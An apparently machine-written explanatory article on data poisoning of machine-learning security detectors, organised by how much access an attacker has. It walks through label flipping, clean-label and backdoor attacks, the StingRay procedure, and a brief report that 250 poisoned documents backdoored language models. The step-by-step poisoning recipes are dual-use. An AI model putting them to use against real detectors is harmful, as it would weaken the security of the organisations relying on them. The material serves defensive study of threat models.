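# How an attacker's level of access changes data poisoning of machine-learning security systems

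## How security systems learn from data that attackers can reach

A learned security system detects attacks or abuse with a model trained on data rather than with rules written by experts. Many malware detectors, spam filters and network intrusion detectors work this way. Much of their training data comes from sources the defender does not control. Strangers send the email, malware authors write the malicious files, and every machine on a network adds to the record of its traffic. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data to change what the model learns. The attacker's success depends heavily on privilege, meaning what the attacker can read, write or trigger in the system that trains and runs the detector.

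Barreno, Nelson and colleagues described the problem in general terms early on, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). They asked whether an adversary could "mis-train" an intrusion detector, either to get a particular intrusion past it or to cause so many errors that administrators would switch it off. They classified attacks by whether the attack alters training or only probes the trained model, whether it targets a few chosen inputs or any input, and whether it lets intrusions through or makes the system unusable. They also pointed out that a detector that keeps learning while in use gives an adversary the chance to shape it, and that a gradual attack may be hard to notice. Their mathematical analysis covered only a deliberately naive detector, and they described their proposed defences as speculative.

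### The path of one sample

When someone uploads a new Windows program to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, the file can end up as training data. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in detail for a research benchmark of 3.2 million files. Commercial pipelines automate the same kind of work and repeat it continuously, according to *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026).

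The first step is collecting data. Each day from late September 2023 to mid-December 2024, Joyce and colleagues selected files that VirusTotal had received for the first time that day. Anyone who can upload files, including an attacker, can add to the data at this step, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). Large security companies also gather files from their customers' machines and exchange them with one another. Spam filters collect incoming messages, and intrusion detectors collect network traffic from the hosts they monitor.

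Software then turns the file into features, the numbers that the model takes as input. EMBER2024 represents a Windows program as a list of 2,568 numbers that describe properties such as its size, the frequency of each byte value, the contents of its headers and the presence of certain strings. Normally only the defender's engineers and the maintainers of any outside libraries the software uses can change it. The uploader can influence the numbers only through the file.

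Each sample is then given a label. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as benign if no antivirus product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and as malicious if five or more unrelated products did. In other settings, an analyst labels the sample, or a user does so by reporting a message as spam. Defenders often buy or download labels from outside suppliers. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) give VirusTotal as an example in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*. Label control is the power to decide which class a training sample gets. Attackers rarely write labels into the database by hand, but they can also exert this control indirectly by choosing the sample that the labeller will judge.

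Defenders filter out unwanted samples using rules that outsiders can try to satisfy but cannot set. Joyce and colleagues dropped files whose status was unclear, files over 100 megabytes, and near-duplicates of any file they had already chosen from the same week. The near-duplicate rule also limits anyone who floods the feed with copies. Dolejš and colleagues simulated a stricter filter, in which three models had to agree on a file before it could enter the training set. It kept 84.5% of the clean data, so the defender would lose some legitimate samples too.

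The defender's engineers then train the model. If they outsource the training or start from a model that someone else trained, that supplier can also modify the model. After deployment, outsiders can submit inputs and sometimes see the verdicts, but they cannot modify the model directly. They can next influence it during retraining, when files and traffic that the detector processed after deployment become training data. In the simple detector that Barreno and colleagues analysed, the new training set consists of exactly the points that the old model accepted as normal, so one mistaken acceptance makes the next more likely.

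### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

The Windows program in this example is training data for a supervised classifier, which learns from labelled examples of both classes. Most malware detectors and spam filters are of this type. An anomaly detector instead learns what normal behaviour looks like from an unlabelled record of past activity. It flags whatever departs from that, so it can catch intrusions that nobody has seen before. To mislead a classifier, an attacker has to get past the labeller and tie some feature to the wrong class. To mislead an anomaly detector, the attacker may only need to appear in the record during training, because the detector treats everything in it as normal unless somebody has removed the attacker's activity.

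Neither type works well for long without new training data. Malware changes, and a classifier does worse on files newer than its training period, an effect known as concept drift. Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate of about 560,000 new malware samples a day. Normal behaviour also drifts in organisations whose systems and networks are always changing, as Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019) observed in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*. They added that the periodic retraining which corrects for drift also makes attacks easier to carry out. NIST gives an industrial example. Operators retrain detectors on a plant's own signals because those signals drift, and an attacker can use the retraining period to make a corrupted sensor's readings look normal. Web firewalls that learn the permitted form of a request from live traffic are exposed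 in the same way, and *WAPP* (2026), which proposes such a firewall, treats the training population as part of the attack surface. A defender could stop updating the training data, but the detector would then become less accurate over time, which is a bad tradeoff in most of these settings.

### Poisoning, evasion and the attacker's goal

In an evasion attack, the attacker disguises a malicious file until the trained detector classifies it as benign. The detector itself is unchanged and treats everyone else's files as before. Poisoning alters the data that the model learns from, so it can change the verdict on inputs that the attacker never touched. An attacker can combine the two. In the attack that Dolejš and colleagues simulated, the attacker trains a surrogate for the victim's model and alters malware until the surrogate classifies it as benign. The altered files then go into the victim's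 feed, where they do damage if the victim's labelling makes the same mistake.

An availability attack tries to make the detector useless overall by causing missed attacks or false alarms. In an early example described by NIST, the attacker sends spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The spam filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts sending legitimate mail to the junk folder. A targeted attack changes the detector's decisions only on chosen samples. Cinà and colleagues imagine a company that sends people large amounts of spam containing a competitor's name, until the recipients' filters reject the competitor's genuine promotions. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model err whenever an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A malware detector with a backdoor might catch other malware as well as before but pass any malicious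 file that contains the trigger, including files the attacker writes a year later. The attacker therefore needs to place the trigger in both the training data and the later file.

According to NIST, availability attacks usually show up in the accuracy figures that defenders already monitor. A targeted attack or a backdoor, however, may leave those figures almost unchanged, because ordinary test samples contain neither the chosen target nor the trigger.

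### Clean labels

The poisoned messages in the competitor's-name attack really are spam, so "spam" is the right label for them. This makes it a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned sample is labelled correctly and the harm comes from what else the sample contains. NIST applies the term "clean-label" to any attack in which the attacker does not control the labels, which could also include cases where the attacker fools the labeller. A separate term, label spoofing, is useful for those cases, in which the attacker alters a sample so that the victim's own labelling process mislabels it.

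In an experiment by Dolejš and colleagues, altered malware harmed the detector when it entered the training set labelled "benign", but performance stayed stable when the same kinds of files were labelled correctly. The most damaging variant, at a poison share of 2.85%, cut the proportion of malware that the detector caught from 94.7% to 86.0%. The experiment was preliminary and used only 12,500 files. Part of the drop also seems to come from the poisoned detector's higher threshold for calling a file malicious, since its false alarms fell from 3.2% to 0.9% and its ability to rank malicious files above benign ones barely changed. The result doesn't show that correct labels are a sufficient defence, because the attacker had designed the files to pass as benign. According to NIST, backdoors built for correct labels typically need more poisoned samples but assume a more realistic attacker.

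### Feature space and problem space

A model takes numbers as input, but an attacker usually has to supply a real object, such as a file, a message or network traffic. Researchers call the space of numerical inputs the feature space and the space of real objects the problem space. The gap between them is small for images, because pixels are already numbers and changing the numbers changes the picture. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) contrasts this with malware, where a feature mapping written by experts converts each program into numbers. This mapping is hard to reverse. An attacker can easily calculate numbers that would mislead the model but may then find, as Dolejš and colleagues point out, that no valid program produces them.

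*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection in industrial networks, summarises the standard account of the gap between changing features and changing real objects, which Pierazzi and colleagues published in 2020. A realistic change must be one that the attacker has the means to make. It must preserve what the object does, survive the defender's preprocessing and look plausible. It also affects other features, so material added to a program to shift one number will alter the file's size and byte counts too. For these reasons, success rates measured in feature space systematically overstate what an attacker could achieve with real objects. Dolejš and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they tried to fool their own surrogate. Changes that followed the gradients of a model that represented the file differently succeeded 0.3% of the time, while a trial-and-error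 search reached 50.8% at its most intensive setting.

How much the gap between files and their extracted features constrains an attacker depends on where the attacker can write data. An attacker who can edit the stored feature table can insert any numbers, but one who can only upload files has to make a file that produces the desired features.

### The poison budget

The poison budget is the amount of poisoned data that an attack needs. Papers often give it as a percentage of the training set, but the percentage alone can make an attack look easier or harder than it is. One percent of EMBER2024's 2,626,000 training files is 26,260 files, and an attacker would have to build each one and get it through collection, labelling and filtering. In contrast, *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports backdoors from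 as little as 0.001% of the training data, which would be ten records in a set of a million and one record in a set of 100,000.

Which of the two figures governs success seems to depend on the attack. Barreno and colleagues worked out a case in which the ratio does. Their detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of *N* normal points and calls everything inside it normal. An attacker who keeps adding points at the sphere's edge drags the average along, but each new point moves it less than the last, because the average now rests on more data. To shift the centre by *D* radii the attacker needs at least

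*N* × (e^*D* − 1)

points. A shift of one radius takes about 1,700 points against 1,000 original ones, and about 1.7 million against a million. This assumes an attacker who knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new data. With honest data still arriving, the cost would be higher.

A backdoor can require about the same number of poisoned samples in a large training set as in a small one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, while 100 documents were not enough for any. The finding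 may not carry over to malware or traffic detectors, since these models generate text. But it shows that when extrapolating from a small experiment to a large system, it can be wrong to assume that an attacker must poison the same percentage of the data.

### Three levels of access

The steps in the pipeline suggest a rough division of attackers by what they can write.

| Level | What the attacker can write | Example | Power over labels |
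|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline access | Stored training data, labels, training code or the model | An intruder on the training server, or a dishonest supplier of models | Direct, if the stored labels are within reach |
| Foothold access | The activity of a host, sensor, device or account that the detector records and learns from | An infected laptop on a monitored network | Usually indirect; an anomaly detector may use no labels |
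| Public-interface access | Only what any outsider may send, such as email, files, traffic or user reports | An upload to a file-scanning service | Indirect, except where user reports serve as labels |

This is a working division, and the literature has no standard one. NIST lists six capabilities, while Apruzzese and colleagues grade access to the detector as full, limited or none. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) starts from whether the victim trains a model from scratch, adapts an existing one or outsources the work. The categories also overlap. In federated learning, where many devices train locally and send their updates to a central server, an attacker who compromises a device gains a foothold and can also write to the model.

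Privilege is also distinct from knowledge. An outsider who has read the published description of a detector's features may understand the detector very well but only be able to send it files. Someone who breaks in and gains write access to the training data may know nothing about the algorithm that will use it.

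## What an attacker's access consists of

An attacker's access consists of several separate powers, and an attacker can have one without the others. The most basic is inserting new samples into the training data, as a malware author does by uploading files to a scanning service. Another is altering samples that are already there. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. The system learns from public vulnerability databases and tweets about each vulnerability. An outsider cannot add a vulnerability to the databases but can post tweets that change the numbers describing an existing one.

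The ability to set labels is a separate kind of access. The tweets in this example don't change the label, because it depends on whether an exploit for the vulnerability exists. Attackers also differ in whether they can see the detector's output. Someone who sends spam to their own account can check which folder it lands in, but a network intrusion detector normally sends its alerts only to administrators. Another difference is whether attackers control the input that the trained detector will classify. A malware author controls their own malware, but a developer who wants a detector to block a rival's harmless app doesn't control that app. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test input.

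### White-box and black-box attackers

Papers usually describe an attacker as white-box, black-box or something in between. These terms describe what the attacker knows about the system and don't specify what the attacker can change. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query the model.

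The terms are also used loosely to describe what an attacker knows. Suciu and colleagues found that the "black-box" attacker in one paper knew every feature the victim used, while the one in another paper had only the raw data. Cinà and colleagues divide black-box attacks into transfer attacks, which require some knowledge of the victim's data or model to train a surrogate, and query attacks, which require access to the victim model's outputs so the attacker can learn from them. Most black-box poisoning attacks up to 2022 relied on surrogates. Cinà and colleagues add that some attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance which test samples the model should get wrong, an assumption earlier papers had not stated.

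### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Cinà and colleagues treat poisoning as a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one optimisation contains another. In a general form, it looks like this:

Attacker: choose *T* from *S* to make *G*(θ(*T*)) as large as possible

Victim: θ(*T*) is the θ that minimises *L*(*T*, θ)

Here *T* is the training set the victim ends up using, and *S* is the collection of training sets the attacker could bring about. The victim fits the model's parameters θ by minimising the training loss *L*, which measures how badly the model fits the data. *G* is the attacker's gain, which might equal 1 if the trained detector lets a particular malicious file through and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker can influence θ only by choosing data, so they have to predict what the victim will learn from it.

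Each power that the attacker loses makes *S* smaller. An attacker with full write access to the stored data can produce any *T*. If the attacker can only insert samples, *T* is the clean set plus some poison, up to the poison budget. Without label control, every added sample carries whatever label the victim's labeller gives it. If the attacker has to supply real files or traffic, *S* excludes every training set containing values that no real object would produce. Features that the attacker can't modify exclude still more training sets. These restrictions only remove options, so they can't improve the best result available to a perfectly informed attacker.

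Of the remaining two powers, control of the test input changes *G*, because the attacker can adapt the malicious file to the poisoned model. The other, access to the detector's output, changes neither *S* nor *G* but helps the attacker predict θ(*T*).

### A worked example

Suppose a malware detector gives every file a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Its training set contains three benign files, which score 1, 2 and 3, and three malicious files, which score 7, 8 and 9. Training finds a centre for each class that minimises the total squared distance to the files in that class. This centre is the class average, so the centres are 2 and 8. The detector passes any file that scores below the midpoint between the centres, 5, and flags the rest. An attacker who wants the detector to pass a malicious file that scores 6 needs to push the midpoint above 6.

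An attacker who can write to the training database can add files with any score and any label. Two files that score 10 and are labeled "benign" raise the benign average to 5.2 and the midpoint to 6.6, so the malicious file passes.

Suppose the attacker no longer controls the labels, and the labeller marks files scoring up to 5 as benign and anything higher as malicious. The attacker's best pair is one file that scores 5 and one that scores 10. The class averages become 2.75 and 8.5, so the midpoint reaches only 5.625. The attacker needs five files to succeed.

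Finally, suppose the attacker can modify only some of the features behind the score, so the benign files they add score at most 4 and the malicious files they add score at most 8. The benign average then stays below 4 and the malicious average cannot rise above 8, so the midpoint stays below 6 no matter how many files they add.

| What the attacker can add | Best two files | Midpoint | Files needed |
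|---|---|---|---|
| Any score, any label | 10 and 10, both labelled benign | 6.6 | 2 |
| Any score, labeller decides | 5 (benign) and 10 (malicious) | 5.625 | 5 |
| Limited scores, labeller decides | 4 and 4 (both benign) | 5.4 | No number is enough |

An attacker who can alter stored samples needs to change only one. Raising a benign file's score from 3 to 10 moves the midpoint to 6.17, whereas inserting a new benign file that scores 10 moves it to exactly 6, which is not enough. An attacker who controls the test input could lower the malicious file's score from 6 to 5. The original detector would still flag the file, but all three poisoned detectors in the table would pass it. An attacker who sees the detector's verdicts could locate the midpoint by submitting files with different scores, without knowing anything about the training data.

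### The FAIL model

Suciu and colleagues proposed a way to describe attackers more precisely than "white-box" and "black-box" allow. Their FAIL model has four dimensions:

- **Features:** which of the victim's features the attacker knows.
- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm, and so which algorithm they use to prepare the attack.
- **Instances:** which labelled training samples the attacker has.
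- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can modify.

The first three are forms of knowledge. They determine how closely the attacker's surrogate matches the victim's model, and so how well the attacker can predict θ(*T*). Only leverage restricts *S*. An attacker can know a feature's value without having leverage over it. For example, anyone can read the severity rating that a public database gives to a vulnerability, but an attacker who posts tweets cannot change it.

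Suciu and colleagues argue that features deserve more attention. Earlier work on whether attacks transfer from a surrogate model to the victim model mostly varied the algorithm. But security companies tend to keep their features secret. A commercial malware detector, for example, may combine features anyone can compute with undisclosed ones such as a file's reputation score.

### How StingRay works

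To test the model, Suciu and colleagues designed StingRay, a targeted attack that makes a classifier misjudge one chosen sample without modifying that sample. The attacker can insert training data but has no label control. In the Android version, the target is a malicious app that the detector would normally catch. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate on whatever samples they have.
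2. They pick a benign app whose features are already close to the target's.
3. They copy some of the target's features into it, such as the permissions that the target requests. In the Android test they copied ten features per app.
4. They estimate how much the new app would harm the surrogate's general performance and discard it if the harm is too great, because a defender might notice such a sample.
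5. They add the app to the poison set and retrain the surrogate.
6. They repeat steps 2 to 5 until the surrogate classifies the target as benign and the poison set has reached a minimum size, or until they run out of budget.
7. They check the surrogate's overall performance. If it has dropped too far, or if the surrogate still catches the target, they abandon the attack. Otherwise they release the apps and wait for the victim to train on them.

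The detector in this test gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up. Training on benign apps that share the target's features lowers the weights of those features, until the target's total falls below the threshold. An attacker who copies more features into each app needs fewer apps, but the labeller is more likely to call those apps malicious.

Suciu and colleagues tested this labelling risk with real files. They tried to make 25,482 poisoned apps by adding entries to the manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its permissions and components, and submitted the 19,632 they could build to VirusTotal. VirusTotal labelled 7,785 of these malicious, but probably not because of the changes, since antivirus products seem to have started flagging the original apps after the dataset was made. It labelled 10,536 of the other 11,847 benign, or 89%. That is only 54% of all the apps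 submitted, but an attacker could avoid many of the malicious labels by first checking whether the original apps are already flagged.

### Results on Android malware

The victim was a reimplementation of Drebin, an Android malware detector published by Arp and colleagues in 2014. The dataset used 545,333 features to describe 123,453 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. Suciu and colleagues ran 1,717 attacks, each using up to 425 poisoned apps, or about 0.5% of the training set. They then restricted the attacker along each dimension, leaving out the check in step 4 so that it would not confound the comparison. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on the attacker's surrogate and the share that also succeeded on the victim.

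| Attacker | Success on surrogate | Success on victim |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Uses a different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Knows the algorithm but not its settings | 38% | 35% |
| Has 10% of the training samples | 69% | 27% |
| Has 43,865 similar samples but none of the victim's | 36% | 29% |
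| Has 8,514 similar samples but none of the victim's | 53% | 21% |
| Can modify only manifest features (about 40% of the total) | 32% | 32% |
| Same, and has 10% of the training samples | 49% | 16% |
| Same, and has 1% of the training samples | 73% | 12% |

Even the unrestricted attacker failed half the time, mostly because it ran out of budget. The successful attacks used 77 apps on average, with a median of 50. They left the detector's overall performance at 99% of its original level, on a measure that combines missed malware and false alarms.

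Hiding features weakened the attack far more than hiding the algorithm did. With 20% of the features, an attacker relying on the surrogate would expect 79% of the attacks to work, but only 3% did. An attacker who can't see the victim's output would struggle to discover this. Losing leverage cut the success rate from 50% to 32% even when the attacker knew everything, and losing training samples as well cut it further.

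Leverage had a larger effect on attacks against a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. Attackers with limited leverage over its features succeeded in 5% of attempts, compared with 63% for attackers with more. The attack on the vulnerability predictor, where the attacker can only post tweets, succeeded in 6% of attempts.

An image classifier gave the opposite result. StingRay succeeded on 70% of targets when the attacker could modify every pixel and on 78% when they could modify only three quarters of them. A smaller *S* can't improve the best available result, but it can improve StingRay's, because StingRay is a heuristic and doesn't find the best poison set. Suciu and colleagues suggest that confining the changes made the poison less conspicuous. With only 100 targets, chance could also explain part of the difference.

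These results are from 2018, and the malware test used one simple classifier. But the finding about features is consistent with a 2026 result from Dolejš and colleagues, in which changes designed against a model that represents the file differently almost never fooled their surrogate. Suciu and colleagues also tested StingRay against published defences, including RONI and micromodels, which a later section covers.

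FAIL has no dimension for control of labels, access to the detector's output or control of the test input. It also assumes that the attacker can get data into the training set, which is often the hardest part of the attack.

### Five elements of a network detector

In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) propose a framework for network intrusion detectors in which that difficulty is central. They assume an attacker who already has a foothold on at least one device in the network and ask how much power this attacker has over five elements.

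The attacker may have read access to the training data, write access to it, or neither. An organisation that builds its own detector usually keeps the data on a well-protected machine. If it buys the detector, the data is on the vendor's network, and an attacker who broke in there could affect every customer.

**Feature set.** The attacker may know all, some or none of the features. Apruzzese and colleagues think partial knowledge is the realistic case, because most detectors of this kind use similar features, such as the duration of a connection. An attacker who steals the training data may still not learn the exact features, since the defender may store raw traffic and compute the features just before training.

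Access to the **detection model** means knowing the trained model's internals, which an attacker is unlikely to learn from an infected laptop. The framework excludes attackers who can modify the detector directly, because they would have easier ways to reach their goals.

An attacker has **oracle power** if they can send inputs to the detector and learn its verdicts. This is hard on a network because each query is suspicious traffic that other defences might notice, and because alerts go to administrators rather than to the attacker. The attacker can still learn the verdicts if the detector automatically blocks what it flags, if they gain access to its console, or if they buy the same product and test inputs on their own copy.

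**Manipulation depth.** The attacker may change the traffic itself (the problem space) or the features extracted from it (the feature space). Changing the features directly would require control of the component that extracts them, so realistic attacks change the traffic.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the most realistic attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. This rules out poisoning, which they say requires write access.

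They do consider a detector that retrains on recent traffic, which gives an attacker with a foothold some indirect write access. But they call poisoning it this way unfeasible without read access, since the attacker can't be sure that the detector will use the samples. This seems too strong. Uncertainty lowers the attacker's chances, but the attacker can still try, and can compensate by producing spare samples, as in StingRay.

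Apruzzese and colleagues then applied the framework to attacks published up to March 2021. Only a few were poisoning attacks, and all of those altered features rather than real traffic. Many papers on evasion gave the attacker complete knowledge of the model or unlimited queries. They looked at four cases in more detail:

- Aiken and Scott-Hayward (2019) assumed only that the attacker knew some of the features. By modifying real traffic, they reduced a detector's detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. Apruzzese and colleagues judged this scenario very realistic.
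- Wu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent that modified botnet traffic and learned from the detector's verdicts. It evaded detection in almost 80% of cases and needed only dozens of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues considered this realistic but less feasible, because of the oracle.
- Li and colleagues (2018) described a poisoning attack that cut accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%. The attacker could read the whole training set and insert samples but could not change existing samples or labels. Apruzzese and colleagues judged it unrealistic, because the attacker needed both read and write access and knew every feature. The datasets were also outdated.
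- Liang and colleagues (2016) attacked the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. They had no access to its training data, features or model, but the filter ran on the user's own computer, so they could query it without limit. They worked out its algorithm, parameters and most important features, then disguised a phishing page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

The Chrome case shows how one kind of access can lead to another. Keeping the features secret was the best protection in the Drebin test, but attackers who can query a detector freely may be able to work out which features it uses.

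The framework's main weakness for studying poisoning is that its "write access" category is too broad. The attacker in Li and colleagues' paper could insert samples but not alter existing ones or change labels, yet the framework gives this attacker the same rating as one who could do all three. The framework also assumes an attacker who is already inside the network, so it barely covers outsiders who submit emails or files.

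### Capabilities and access rights

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy defines six attacker capabilities. Training data control lets an attacker insert or modify training samples, and model control lets them change the model's parameters. Testing data control lets them change the inputs to the finished model. Source code control covers the learning algorithm and any outside libraries it uses, and query access lets them submit inputs and see the predictions. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that marks attacks in which the attacker does not control the labels.

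NIST uses the list to specify what each attack requires. A clean-label backdoor, for example, needs training data control and testing data control under the label limit. An attacker with source code control can also plant a backdoor. Unlike the five-element framework, the list separates labels from samples and puts all knowledge in its own category. But it treats inserting and modifying samples as one capability and has no equivalent of leverage, so an intruder who edits the feature table and an outsider who uploads files both have "training data control".

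*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) starts from the access rights that computer systems already use. For each asset, such as a training file or a model, it records whether a person or program has no rights, user rights or root rights (full control), or alternatively no access, read access or write access. A user with write access to the training file can modify or delete it. A defender can check rights like these against the system's actual settings, which is harder to do with a category like "training data control".

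The scheme works well for intrusions. In one of the 89 attack scenarios that Tidjon and Khomh studied, Microsoft's security testers used valid accounts to enter the company's internal network, where they found the training data and model file for a machine-learning service. They used these to craft inputs and ran them against the live service. An access table would show exactly which rights made this possible.

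Tidjon and Khomh define access by the attacker's rights over the victim's assets. A black-box attacker has no rights over any of them and can only send queries, while a white-box attacker can read or write some of them. In their formal model, only the white-box attacker can poison. This definition works badly for poisoning by outsiders. A spammer has no rights over a mail provider's training file but can influence what the provider's software writes to it, because the software may copy in the spammer's messages. The definition also puts an attacker who can only read the training data in the same class as one who can rewrite it.

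The table compares how the four schemes handle the powers that matter most for poisoning.

| Power | FAIL | Five elements | NIST | Access rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting and altering samples | Varies by application | Combined as write access | Combined as training data control | Combined as write access |
| Setting labels | Assumed absent in StingRay | Not separate | Label limit | Not separate |
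| Seeing the output | No dimension | Oracle | Query access | Separate from the rights |
| Controlling the test input | Assumed absent in StingRay | Assumed | Testing data control | Not separate |
| Modifying only some features | Leverage | Not separate | Absent | Absent |

None of the four schemes has a category for the chance that a submitted sample will enter the training set. For an outsider whose samples have to pass filters such as EMBER2024's near-duplicate rule, that chance can matter as much as any of the powers in the table.

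## Write access to training data, labels or models

An attacker with pipeline access can write to the stored training data, its labels, the training code or the finished model. Stored samples have already passed collection, labelling and filtering, so the attacker does not have to get anything through those steps. Few attackers have all of this access. For example, a worker who labels samples may never see the model, and an intruder with a stolen password for the data server may be unable to reach it.

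### Flipping labels

In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels of stored samples. In the small malware detector from the previous section, the benign files score 1, 2 and 3, and the malicious files score 7, 8 and 9. The detector passes files that score below 5, the midpoint between the two averages. If the attacker relabels the files that score 7 and 8 as benign, the benign average rises to 4.2 and the malicious average to 9. The midpoint moves to 6.6, so the detector passes the malicious file that scores 6. Relabelling one file isn't enough, because even the best choice moves the midpoint only to 5.875.

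An attacker who can also add samples can directly insert the file they want the detector to pass, labeled "benign". According to *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), an attacker who controls labels needs only this step for a targeted attack. Fooling the small detector would take four copies, because it stores only an average for each class, but a neural network can often fit a single unusual sample. StingRay, which has no label control, needed 77 poisoned apps on average, though against a different kind of model.

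Label flipping can also make a model fail on a whole class. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested this outside security, on a neural network that identifies vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings. Changing fewer than 0.5% of the training labels (fewer than 48 recordings) from truck to car made the network fail on trucks. The percentage looks small partly because it is a share of the labels for all six vehicle classes, and only truck labels were changed.

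A record with the features of an attack and a label flipped to "benign" is unusual, so a defender who runs anomaly detection on the data before training may find it, as Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*. Correctly labelled poison is more likely to escape this check.

### A backdoor with attacker-chosen labels

Label flipping changes the verdict on inputs that resemble the mislabelled samples. A backdoor gives the attacker more control, because any later attack can carry the trigger. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths with Application to Intrusion Detection*, planted one in a network intrusion detector so that they could test a method for removing it. The detector is a small neural network that reads summaries of network connections,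 each with 121 features, and classifies them as benign or malicious. The data came from simulated attacks on a small company's network and contained about 1.9 million records. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger. Høyheim and colleagues used the time-to-live field, a number in each packet's header that limits how many routers the packet can pass through. A sender can easily change it, and it normally says little about whether traffic is malicious. They picked a value that did not occur in the clean data.
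2. The attacker writes the trigger into some of the training records. In this experiment it went into 1% of them, split equally between malicious and benign traffic.
3. The attacker changes the label of the malicious records with the trigger to "benign". Every record that contains the trigger now has that label.
4. The victim trains the model as usual. In the relabelled records, the other features all point to an attack. Only the trigger distinguishes these records from ordinary attacks, so the network fits them by giving the trigger a very strong influence.
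5. The victim tests the model on clean data and sees nothing wrong. Here it classified 99.29% of all records and 91.34% of the malicious ones correctly.
6. The attacker sends a real attack that contains the trigger. The detector's accuracy on malicious records fell to 5.19% with the trigger present, and to zero in a second experiment that used two time-to-live features.

The attacker needs label control for step 3. Without it, they could add the trigger only to records that really are benign. The network could then classify those records correctly from their other features, so it would tend to rely less on the trigger. This is why clean-label backdoors, which a later section covers, tend to need more poisoned samples.

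Overall accuracy was a poor warning sign in this experiment. The detector scored 97.79% even when every test record contained the trigger, because only about 2% of the test records were malicious.

The 1% budget comes to about 19,000 records. If half of them were malicious, the attacker relabelled roughly one in six of all the attacks in the dataset. Høyheim and colleagues tried no smaller share, so 1% is not an established minimum. They also planted the backdoor and trained the model themselves, on a single simulated dataset. The test set seems to have contained few malicious records, since all the percentages for them match whole numbers out of 231.

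### Backdoors from 0.001% of the training data

Spelter and colleagues needed far less poisoned data. Their detector was a larger neural network trained on a public benchmark of network flows, with over 80 features per flow. The trigger was an unusual value in one or two features, such as connection length or the time between packets. Accuracy on clean traffic stayed at about 97%.

For brute-force attacks, in which an intruder tries many passwords, the backdoor's success rate depended heavily on small differences in the budget.

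| Share of training data | Poisoned flows per million | Attack flows that passed with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 28% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 79% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100% |

Ten flows in a million therefore produced a backdoor that failed most of the time against this type of attack. Some timing features and a pair of features that measure packets per second were better triggers, working almost every time at very small shares of poisoned flows. Spelter and colleagues don't report the size of their training set, so the shares can't be converted into exact counts.

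The paper assumes an attacker with "limited control over the training data" and no direct access to the model's internals. The attack modifies training samples, which an outsider who can only insert samples could not do. But the paper never specifies who sets the labels. If the attacker relabelled attack flows as benign, the method needs label control and write access to the stored training data. If the attacker altered only flows that were already benign, someone with much less access might be able to do the same. The 0.001% figure therefore can't be used as the poisoning rate for an attacker who has no control over labels.

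The experiment also changed the features directly. Changing only the packets per second, for example, produces a record that no real connection would generate, because the rate no longer matches the packet count and duration. The attacker faces the same problem after deployment, when real traffic has to show the trigger. The result therefore seems to apply most clearly to an attacker who can write to the feature table, and it may understate what other attackers would need.

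### Corrupting a replay memory

Some defenders update a detector on new traffic instead of retraining it on everything they have. A neural network updated this way tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is a replay memory, a small store of old samples that the defender mixes into every update. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning*, built a detector with a replay memory and then attacked that memory. Their attacker can write to the stored samples, for example by compromising the store or the labelling process that feeds it, but has no access to the model.

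The detector learned eight classes of traffic in four stages, two at a time. Benign traffic appeared only in the first stage. The memory kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the training records in each class. After every stage, the attacker gave each stored record a random wrong label. By the end, accuracy had fallen from 99.95% to 0.53% with the smallest memory and 0.52% with the two larger ones.

The 1% figure is the size of the memory, and the attacker flipped every label in it. The smallest memory held about 6,800 records by the final stage. Size made almost no difference because the detector had no other source of information about the older classes, so it learned only wrong labels for them from a memory of any size.

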